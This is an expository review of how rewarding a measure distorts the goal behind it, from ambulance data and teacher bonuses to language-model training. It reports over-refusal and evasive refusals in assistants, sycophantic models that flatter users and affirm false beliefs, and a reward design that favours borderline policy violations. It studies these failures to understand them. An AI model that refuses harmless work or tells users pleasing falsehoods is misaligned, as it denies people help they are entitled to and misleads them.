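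Workers' response to the bonus depended on how the factory already paid them. Among those on a flat wage, the bonus greatly increased output but sharply reduced quality. Those who already earned a basic piece rate increased their output only a little, and the quality of their work did not change.

A likely reason is that workers on piece rates had already shifted most of the effort they could towards quantity. If so, an employer who tested the bonus only on them would wrongly conclude that paying for quantity does not harm quality, because the harm would have happened before the test began. Anyone evaluating a new incentive can make the same mistake when an older one already favours the same measure.

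### Teachers in Kenya and India

Teachers are the standard example of the multitask problem. Two randomised trials of teacher bonuses reached very different results, and much of the difference comes from the tests they used.

In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied 100 primary schools in rural Kenya. They randomly chose 50 of the schools to take part in a program that gave teachers prizes if their pupils had the highest scores in government exams or improved the most. A pupil who missed the exam counted against the school, to stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away.

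The scheme improved almost exactly what its formula rewarded. Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes, and more of the enrolled pupils took them. But pupils did no better on separate exams that carried no reward, and just as many dropped out of school. Teachers came to school no more often and set no more homework, though they held more exam preparation sessions.

The Indian trial was larger and went better. In *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman compared 200 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh that received bonuses with 100 that did not. Teachers earned the bonuses individually in half of the 200 schools and as a group in the other half. Bonuses depended on how much pupils' scores in mathematics and language improved.

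After two years, pupils in the schools with bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. The mathematics gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. Pupils also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonus. Teachers were absent as often as before, but they were more likely to set extra work and hold extra classes.

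In India, the tests mixed routine textbook-style questions with ones that required pupils to apply an idea in an unfamiliar way. Teachers could not prepare pupils for the unfamiliar questions just by drilling old papers. Better reading and arithmetic also help a child to learn science. However, the two trials took place in different countries and offered different prizes, so the tests may not account for the whole difference.

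### What seems to decide the outcome

The studies suggest that rewarding measured work affects unrewarded work differently depending on how the two are related. In A&E, a shorter stay means earlier treatment, which can keep a patient alive. In Andhra Pradesh, learning to read helps pupils in other subjects. In both cases, improving the measure also improved things that nobody rewarded. At the eye clinic, by contrast, an appointment for a new patient used up time that an existing patient needed.

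How staff raise the figure also depends on how difficult each method is. If an ambulance arrives twenty seconds after the eight-minute target, staff can take twenty seconds off the record. Reaching the patient sooner may require another vehicle or a closer depot. Small false corrections that just meet a target should therefore be common where staff keep their own records, and inspectors found this pattern in the ambulance data. When false entries are hard to make, as they seem to have been in A&E by 2011, staff have more reason to change the work itself. They may still choose the easiest change, such as admitting a patient to stop the clock.

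Larger rewards raise the return on each of these routes. Star ratings pushed ambulance trusts to respond faster, but also gave them more reason to record false times. If a principal strengthens a reward after seeing little response, she will get more real improvement only if it takes less effort than the alternatives. The medical groups in California saw little of either the harm or the benefit.

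People's motives also differ. Bevan and Hood describe some providers as "saints", who report their own failures, and others as "honest triers", who don't hide bad results but don't volunteer them either. "Reactive gamers" share the goals of those who set the targets but game the system when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and falsify data to hide what they are doing. The system can change how many people fall into each group, because honest staff who see others gain from false figures learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

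None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time. The comparisons cross countries, decades and professions, so they support a list of things to check more than a rule for predicting the result. The most useful check is probably to work out what else should get better if the improvement in the figure is real, and then see whether it did.

### How organisations live with conflicting goals

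The evidence so far concerns how people respond to a target set from above. Organisation theorists have also asked how organisations keep going for years without settling the conflicts between their goals. They have described at least three ways, each of which hides a trade-off differently.

#### Attending to goals in turn

Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that firms usually deal with conflicting goals one at a time instead of resolving the conflict. A firm whose factory managers want steady production and whose customers want special orders may satisfy the managers until complaints build up, then turn to the customers. Because the demands don't arrive at the same time, nobody has to say how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Spare resources, which Cyert and March call slack, make this easier because the goals then conflict less often.

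In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, organisations with many goals performed better when managers switched from one goal to another over time. This approach works badly if the neglected goal can't wait, as with a patient who is losing his sight. It also misleads anyone who measures a goal only while the organisation is attending to it.

In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender found that US nursing homes employed more and better staff around the time of their inspection, admitted fewer people and temporarily discharged more. Nearly all these changes disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings therefore probably overstate the quality of ordinary care, though they still help to predict which homes are better than others.

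#### Keeping formal compliance apart from the work

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan noted that organisations depend on outsiders for money and approval. Governments and professional bodies expect certain rules, job titles and plans, whether or not these suit the work. An organisation that followed them all closely might do its work badly, but one that openly refused would lose support. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations adopt the formal structure and then loosen its connection to daily work. Managers avoid close inspection and trust staff to act in good faith. Later writers usually call this decoupling.

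The hallway trolleys are a clear example, since the hospital met the definition of a bed while the patient stayed on a trolley. The extra A&E admissions are more ambiguous, because doctors met a time target by changing a patient's official status while the amount of treatment stayed about the same. If they would otherwise have sent someone home before it was safe, admission may have protected that patient from the target's effects.

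Decoupling can happen without false records or any intention to deceive, whereas Volkswagen's emissions software, covered in a later section, was designed to detect the test. Often everyone involved knows that the form and the work differ, and outsiders may prefer not to look too closely. But if the principal later needs to know how the work is going, she will have little more than compliance figures, from which she can no longer learn much.

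#### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Both of these accounts assume that people know the difference between the measure and the goal, but people can also lose sight of that difference. A manager who wants satisfied customers may come to think that a high survey score is what satisfaction means. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler named this "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation* (2012). They suggest that people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing.

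In their experiments, managers acted as if the measure were the strategy, even when this worked against the strategy. Tying pay to a single measure made the problem worse, and tying it to several measures of the same strategy reduced that added effect. But incentives weren't the whole explanation, because managers continued to favour the measure after the experimenters removed the incentive, and even when favouring it cost them money. An employee who is only gaming a bonus should stop in either case.

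Acting on a measure may also change what people believe about it. Jeremiah Bentley found in 2019 that people whose pay depended on a measure distorted their decisions to raise it, then came to believe more strongly that it drove the real outcome. They may have changed their beliefs to fit what they had done. When Bentley let people explain their decisions in writing, they distorted those decisions less and were less likely to confuse the measure with the goal.

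In 2019, Michael Harris and Tayler used the idea of surrogation to explain the scandal at Wells Fargo, the US bank whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank wanted long-term relationships with customers and counted how many products it sold to each one. According to Harris and Tayler, its managers let the count replace that goal. We can't tell from the case how much surrogation contributed, because employees also faced ordinary pressure to meet sales targets, and those who opened the unrequested accounts presumably knew they weren't building relationships.

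Choi, Hecht and Tayler found in a later study that managers were less prone to surrogation if they had helped to choose the strategy. Discussing the strategy without a say in the choice didn't seem to help in the same way. Paul Black and colleagues then found that surrogation can begin as soon as managers see a measure, even if their pay doesn't depend on it and they have been told it matters no more than any other. This strengthens Austin's doubt that organisations can keep measurement for information separate from measurement for motivation.

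## Helpfulness against harmlessness in language models

Developers of chat assistants usually want a model to be both helpful and harmless. For most requests, such as one for a soup recipe, a model can easily be both. The objectives conflict when a request is harmful or merely looks harmful. The model can then fail by giving a harmful answer or by over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. A refusal does no harm by itself, so developers who score a model only on harm will tend to get a lot of refusals.

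### The first helpful and harmless assistants

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this conflict at Anthropic. They trained models with up to 52 billion parameters, using two sets of crowdworker preferences. For the helpfulness set, workers asked for help with any text-based task and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful replies, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the *more harmful* of the two. In both tasks, the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

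The first round of data collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones. Later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming ones. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and later found that their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time.

The helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflicted. A reward model trained on one set did much worse than chance on the other, so it tended to score replies higher when workers on the other task had rated them lower.

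Early in Bai and colleagues' project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help if a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. To score well on red-teaming prompts, a model only has to recognise a risky request and decline it, while helpfulness takes knowledge and has no such shortcut. Late in training, the model's harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, but its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, models similarly learned to be brief sooner than they learned to be accurate.

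Asking people to choose the more harmful reply made the problem worse. Each choice made the conversation more harmful, so after the first turn the data contained little guidance on how to reply well to a harmful request. A good reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it, which the researchers called "hostage negotiation". The models had little chance to learn that this was better than a bare refusal.

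The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This increased the penalty for blanket caution but didn't show the model how to decline well. To teach that, they recommended that workers pick the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst.

Model size also affected the trade-off. When the researchers multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Because the larger model lost less accuracy, much of the small model's loss was probably due to interference or a shortage of capacity.

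### How the labels rewarded evasion

A second Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), traced part of the conflict to how workers labelled replies. The workers judged only harm, so they rewarded evasive replies, which are harmless. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

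In the new paper's tests, the researchers told workers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained any objection. The harmlessness gap between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was then much smaller than in the earlier paper. The jointly trained model's harmlessness score even fell late in training, probably because the model was becoming more evasive and workers now marked down evasive replies.

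The researchers had also switched to a different supplier of workers and started from improved models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rating instructions. It still suggests that the size of the measured conflict depended heavily on one line in those instructions. In the terms of the first section, some of the conflict was a conflict of measurement.

Constitutional AI also replaced the human labels for harm. The method has two stages:

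1. A helpful model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer according to a written principle and revises it. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the revised answers.
2. An AI model compares pairs of replies according to the principles. Its choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness, train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

The second stage used about 183,000 AI judgements of harm and 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, the resulting models were less harmful than those trained on human labels, and they were almost never evasive.

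Part of that advantage may come from the test. Workers marked down evasive answers, but the comparison model had been trained on older labels that rewarded them. Models trained too long with the new method also became overly harsh or answered most red-teaming prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." The researchers reduced these problems by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory or excessive reactions. The written principles were easier to correct than thousands of separate human choices, but a model could still learn to satisfy them with formulaic answers.

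### Separate scores for help and harm

In *SAFE RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) kept human labels but did not ask workers to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Workers at their data partner first marked each reply as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. Then they ranked the replies to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank first for helpfulness and a refusal first for harmlessness.

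Asking workers about helpfulness and safety separately made their labels more consistent. Pairs of workers agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and about 67% of safety judgements, but only about 62% of overall preferences. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

The two rankings train two networks. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model scores harm. The safe and unsafe labels fix the cost model's zero point, so that harmful replies should score above zero and harmless ones below it. Training then solves

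maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in the earlier example of accuracy and brevity.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they constrained the average cost. With d set to 0, a model could meet the limit even if one reply in ten was seriously harmful, with a cost of +8, as long as the rest each had a cost of −1.

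Alpaca-7B, a small model based on Meta's LLaMA, went through three rounds of this training, with new red-teaming prompts from the second round on. Workers labelled 53.08% of the original model's replies to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also preferred the final model on both objectives. Its rating gains imply that it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

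To test whether Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier helped, the researchers also trained models with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. High weights made the models more harmless but less helpful, and low weights did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Safe RLHF still did better in GPT-4's evaluations.

That gain is hard to explain, because in principle some fixed weight should produce the same result. The multiplier itself becomes a fixed weight once it settles, and a model can mix different kinds of reply to reach any average between them. The gain might come from how the multiplier changes during training, since lowering it when replies are already safe avoids pushing them into needless caution. It might also come from the gaps between the seven fixed weights, since the best value could lie between 1 and 2.

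The rate that fell to 2.45% also covers only harmful replies. The higher helpfulness rating suggests that the model didn't reach that rate by refusing everything, but neither figure measures how often it refused harmless requests that look dangerous.

### What mixed training does to a reward model

The studies so far judge the conflict by a model's behaviour. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for it inside the reward models. They used six small language models, three from the SmolLM2 family and three versions of GPT-2, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters. From each they trained one reward model on helpfulness data, one on harmlessness data and one on both. They did this from three different random starting points, producing 54 reward models.

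They then used 25 tasks from three public collections to test whether each model scored the better reply higher. The table shows average accuracy on eight tasks in which the model chooses between two replies, so guessing would score 50%. LLMBar's adversarial tests pair a reply that follows the instruction with one that is only superficially helpful. XSTest contains requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, and others that deserve a refusal.

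| Task | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (Hard): ordinary instructions | 96% | 16% | 94% | 0.96 |
| Refusing offensive requests | 19% | 99% | 87% | 0.87 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0% | 96% | 42% | 0.43 |
| XSTest: should refuse | 12% | 99% | 86% | 0.86 |
| XSTest: should respond | 91% | 6% | 64% | 0.68 |
| LLMBar: GPT-4 instructions | 23% | 65% | 22% | 0.26 |
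| LLMBar: handwritten | 21% | 65% | 21% | 0.24 |
| LLMBar: neighbouring instructions | 23% | 74% | 21% | 0.24 |

The XSTest rows show how over-refusal can begin in the reward model. When a harmless request sounded alarming, reward models trained only on harmlessness data scored the proper answer above the refusal only 6% of the time. Any assistant trained to maximise such a reward would learn to refuse these requests. Adding helpfulness data raised the figure to 64%, but the mixed models then scored refusal of a dangerous request above compliance less than half the time.

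#### The retention measure

Retention is the share of pairs judged correctly by at least one of the two specialists that the mixed model also judges correctly:

retention = pairs that both the mixed model and at least one specialist get right / pairs that at least one specialist gets right

Suppose the helpful-only model is right on 60 out of 100 pairs, the harmless-only model on 50, and both on 30, so at least one of them is right on 80. If the mixed model is right on 48 of those 80, its retention is 0.6. Across all tasks, Tanwar and Atanasova found average retention of 0.57 for helpfulness and 0.62 for harmlessness. They conclude that joint training preserves broad habits, such as following ordinary instructions and refusing offensive requests, but loses finer judgement.

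The helpful-only models did no better on the adversarial tests than the mixed models, at 21% to 23%. Only the harmless-only models did well, so the mixed models did not keep an ability that came with the harmlessness data. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to replies that seem helpful but are not.

Another explanation fits the table at least as well. Each specialist is usually wrong where the other is usually right. Helpfulness data may teach a model to favour replies that look thorough, and harmlessness data may teach it to reject them. A model that always picked the less impressive reply would do well on the adversarial pairs without understanding the instruction, and would fail on AlpacaEval, as the harmless-only models did.

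This also limits what retention can measure. If two specialists are near-opposites, at least one of them is right on almost every pair, so retention is almost the same as the mixed model's accuracy, which is why the last two columns of the table are close. A retention of 0.24 therefore needn't mean the mixed model lost three-quarters of a real skill.

#### Shared neurons

To locate each objective in the network, Tanwar and Atanasova measured how strongly each neuron (a single unit in a layer) responded to helpfulness or harmlessness data. They then set the outputs of the top 10% of neurons for each objective to zero, a test called ablation.

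Ablating the harmless-only model's top neurons lowered its scores on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points. It lost between 22 and 30 points on six tasks but gained about 25 and 27 on the two where an answer was better than a refusal. The neurons seem to promote refusal whether or not it is right. After the same ablation, the helpful-only model lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks.

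About half of the neurons that were important to either specialist were important to both. Randomly drawn sets with the same number of neurons per layer overlapped by only 30%. In the mixed models, removing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while removing the neurons specific to one objective lowered them by at most 1.2. With an overlap of one half, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which is too small a difference to explain why removing it did so much more damage.

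Shared neurons could serve both objectives or be a source of conflict between them. To find out, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model and checked whether the two transplants moved its accuracy in the same direction. They scored agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, so the transplants usually moved accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, so the transplants agreed about as often as they disagreed. The evidence of conflict is therefore much stronger for harmlessness tasks.

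#### How far the result extends

In SmolLM2, mixing reduced accuracy less as the models grew. On held-out comparisons from the training data, the mixed model was about 6 points less accurate than the average specialist at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. This agrees with Anthropic's 2022 findings. GPT-2 showed no such trend, though results for its largest version varied widely between runs.

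The gap on the adversarial tests did not close in the same way. At 1.7 billion parameters, the mixed model still scored between 27% and 30% on the three LLMBar tests, while the harmless-only model scored between 54% and 73%. A developer who checked only held-out training data would have seen a loss of about one point.

All the reward models are tiny by current standards, and Tanwar and Atanasova studied their scores without using them to train an assistant. Training might magnify these errors by teaching an assistant to produce replies that the reward model overrates, or the assistant might rarely produce the kind of reply that the reward model scores wrongly.

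The experiment is also limited by its use of a single dataset, which Bai and colleagues collected in 2022 with labels that rewarded evasion. Some of the conflict among the neurons may therefore reflect conflict in the labels. Repeating the experiment with labels that favour explained refusals would help show how much. This matters in practice because developers have used the dataset to train more than 500 publicly available reward models.

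### From refusals to safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, so a malicious user would only have had to reword the request to get the details.

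Some requests are dual-use, meaning that the information could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who might be preparing a firework display or building explosives. A full answer could help an attacker, but a refusal would withhold help from users with legitimate purposes.

OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the user's apparent intention. Fine-tuning first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and on safety and multiplies the scores:

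reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a useful alternative or a well-explained refusal. Invented scores for a dual-use request show the effect.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

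A bare refusal now scores lower than a safe reply that gives the user something, a distinction that models did not learn from Anthropic's first labels. But the borderline violation in the last row scores highest. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly keeping to the safety policy, yet multiplying the two scores lets extra helpfulness offset a borderline violation. How often that happens depends on how steeply the safety score falls near the policy's limit.

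The researchers tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. In the controlled comparison, safe completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts. Overall, they report that safe completion made models substantially more helpful and their remaining failures less severe.

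Whether the helpfulness result holds depends on the user. The researchers averaged helpfulness only over replies they had graded safe, to avoid crediting models for dangerous help. When a refusal-trained model answers a dual-use question in full, that reply drops out of its average, while its refusals stay in. But the full answer may have been what an honest user needed. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 declined to give any figures and suggested manufacturers' data and a licensed technician. This would give a professional planning a display less direct help than o3's answer.

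OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old rule required models to refuse anything that resembled advice for wrongdoing, while the new one forbids only replies that would materially lower the barrier to harm. For instance, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. Some of the extra helpfulness therefore comes from redefining what counts as harmful, which OpenAI could have done without a new training method.

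Researchers are still looking for alternatives to bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries only to steer a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses.

### Along the frontier or outward

A newer model can do better on both objectives by getting closer to the frontier, without pushing it outward. The assistants of 2022 were well short of the frontier, because other replies would have been as safe as "see a therapist" and far more useful. Better labels and the reward for explained refusals mostly helped models give those replies. Greater capability can move the frontier itself, for example when a model becomes better at telling whether a question about poison comes from a novelist or a poisoner.

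Developers report the relevant rates in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests at release. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 replied harmlessly to 98.76% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. The rate of harmful replies therefore fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests. It also refused 0.23% of benign requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. If the tests are comparable, Opus 4.5 gave about 102 fewer harmful replies per 10,000 harmful requests than Opus 4.1, and 10 more refusals per 10,000 benign ones. If sensitive but benign requests are ten times as common as harmful ones, the two changes affect about the same number of users. Whether the change was an improvement then depends on how much worse a harmful reply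 is than a needless refusal.

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 describe one model that may have improved the trade-off between harmlessness and over-refusal, and another that may only have exchanged one failure for the other. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless replies to single harmful requests, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. This is a real advance if earlier models could match either result only by doing worse on the other. On cybersecurity tests in the programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. That looks like the same trade-off with a more cautious setting. Sonnet 5 could also have improved the trade-off while becoming more cautious, but we could only know by testing Sonnet 4.6 at the same level of caution.

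A model that rarely refuses harmless requests and rarely gives harmful replies can still have problems that neither rate measures. Anthropic found that Opus 5's replies were too long and detailed in some conversations about harm reduction, where the aim is to make a risky activity less dangerous. Such a reply is not a refusal, and a grader may not call it harmful. Anthropic also reported that Claude Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests but gave some worse replies to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of these problems by changing the model's standing instructions in its own app, and planned to address them in training later.

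Some refusals happen outside the model. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous uses and block them. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger cyber capabilities, and accepts that the classifiers will block some benign work. These classifiers make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. An over-refusal rate for the model alone would leave out these blocks, although they stop a user's work just as a refusal by the model would.

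The evidence supports the view that the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness has eased since 2022 for plainly harmful requests and for harmless ones that only sound alarming, which a capable model can often tell apart. Dual-use requests are harder because an honest user and a malicious one can send the same words. A model with no other information has to give both the same reply, so its developers have to decide how much detail to withhold from the honest user.

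## User approval and warmth against accuracy

Users can see when a model refuses, but they may not notice when a pleasing answer is wrong. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them, can therefore raise a model's ratings while its answers get worse. Developers can cause it by rewarding users' approval, and perhaps also by training a model only to sound kind.

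### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

For each update of this kind, OpenAI tests many small changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the result. Its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals with different weights. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it.

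The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a user who has just read something pleasant and false has little reason to give one.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check and that the changes together weakened that signal. It also thinks the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

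An invented example shows how changes can pass tests separately but fail together. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.4. The model starts by giving both answers equally often, and the penalty β for moving away from its earlier behaviour is 0.2. After training, the odds of a flattering answer are e^(−lead/0.2).

| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | Share of flattering answers |
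|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 5% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 27% |
| All three | −0.2 | 73% |

Each of the three changes alone adds about four percentage points of flattery. A developer who added up these results would expect about 13%, but together the changes produce 73%.

#### Why the release tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. These tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measured much the same user approval as the new training signal.

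None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable test results and released the update.

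The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

#### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI knew what it had changed, what its tests had found and what its testers had reported, but its explanation of the cause is much less certain. The company called it an early assessment, and did not support it with a comparison between the released model and one trained without the thumbs signal, or give the weights of the signals. In a shorter, earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

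OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. MIT researchers have since found such evidence in a study that used two weeks of real conversations. MIT News reports that context from these conversations made four of the five models more agreeable. A condensed user profile in the model's memory had the largest effect.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. Most of these changes give OpenAI evidence about a model beyond users' immediate approval.

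### Training models to sound warm

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, so we can't tell from it what any one of them did. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, isolated the effect of a warmer style in a controlled experiment. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to be warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

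To check that the models had become warmer, the researchers used a score that compares how probable a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

The researchers tested each model, before and after this training, on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medicine (MedQA). In some versions of the questions, the user also expressed a feeling or a false belief. GPT-4o graded the models' free-text answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human judgements.

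| Test or condition | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |
| Average for questions with no added context | 7.43 |
| User expresses deference to the model | 5.24 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User expresses an emotion and states a false belief | 12.1 |

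Ibrahim and colleagues summarise the result as an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points. That range is well above the averages in the table, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions. The average increase is still large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. It amounts to about 60% more errors.

*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the university's press release (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), restated the range of 10 to 30 percentage points as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which means something different. If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes would raise its error rate to between 22% and 26%, while a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points would take it to between 30% and 50%.

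The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. One user said they thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina and asked whether this was true. The original model answered no and explained how Hitler died in Berlin, but the warm model called the story intriguing and claimed declassified documents supported it.

The warm models scored about the same as before on standard benchmarks of broad knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 percentage points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the models to be warm instead of changing their parameters, they got similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

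#### What the cold models rule out

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported this control for only two models, with significant differences in about 90% of conditions.

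The cold models didn't get worse, as they should have if the conversations or the fine-tuning procedure had caused the errors. Shorter answers also explain little of the effect. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 percentage points.

The control leaves other explanations open. A direct style may itself improve accuracy, so fine-tuning could have harmed both sets of models while the cold style offset the harm in one. The warm rewriting may also have changed some facts. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals, but if 2% of all the replies had become less accurate, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 36% of the time. The control didn't cover Llama-8b or Mistral-Small.

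### An objection from ordinary fine-tuning

One way to test the first of these explanations is to train on the same conversations without changing the tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, training three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source that Ibrahim and colleagues used. One version of the conversations kept the original replies, and another had warm ones. The table averages their results on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, which both studies used.

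| Model | Change in accuracy, original tone | Change in accuracy, warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |
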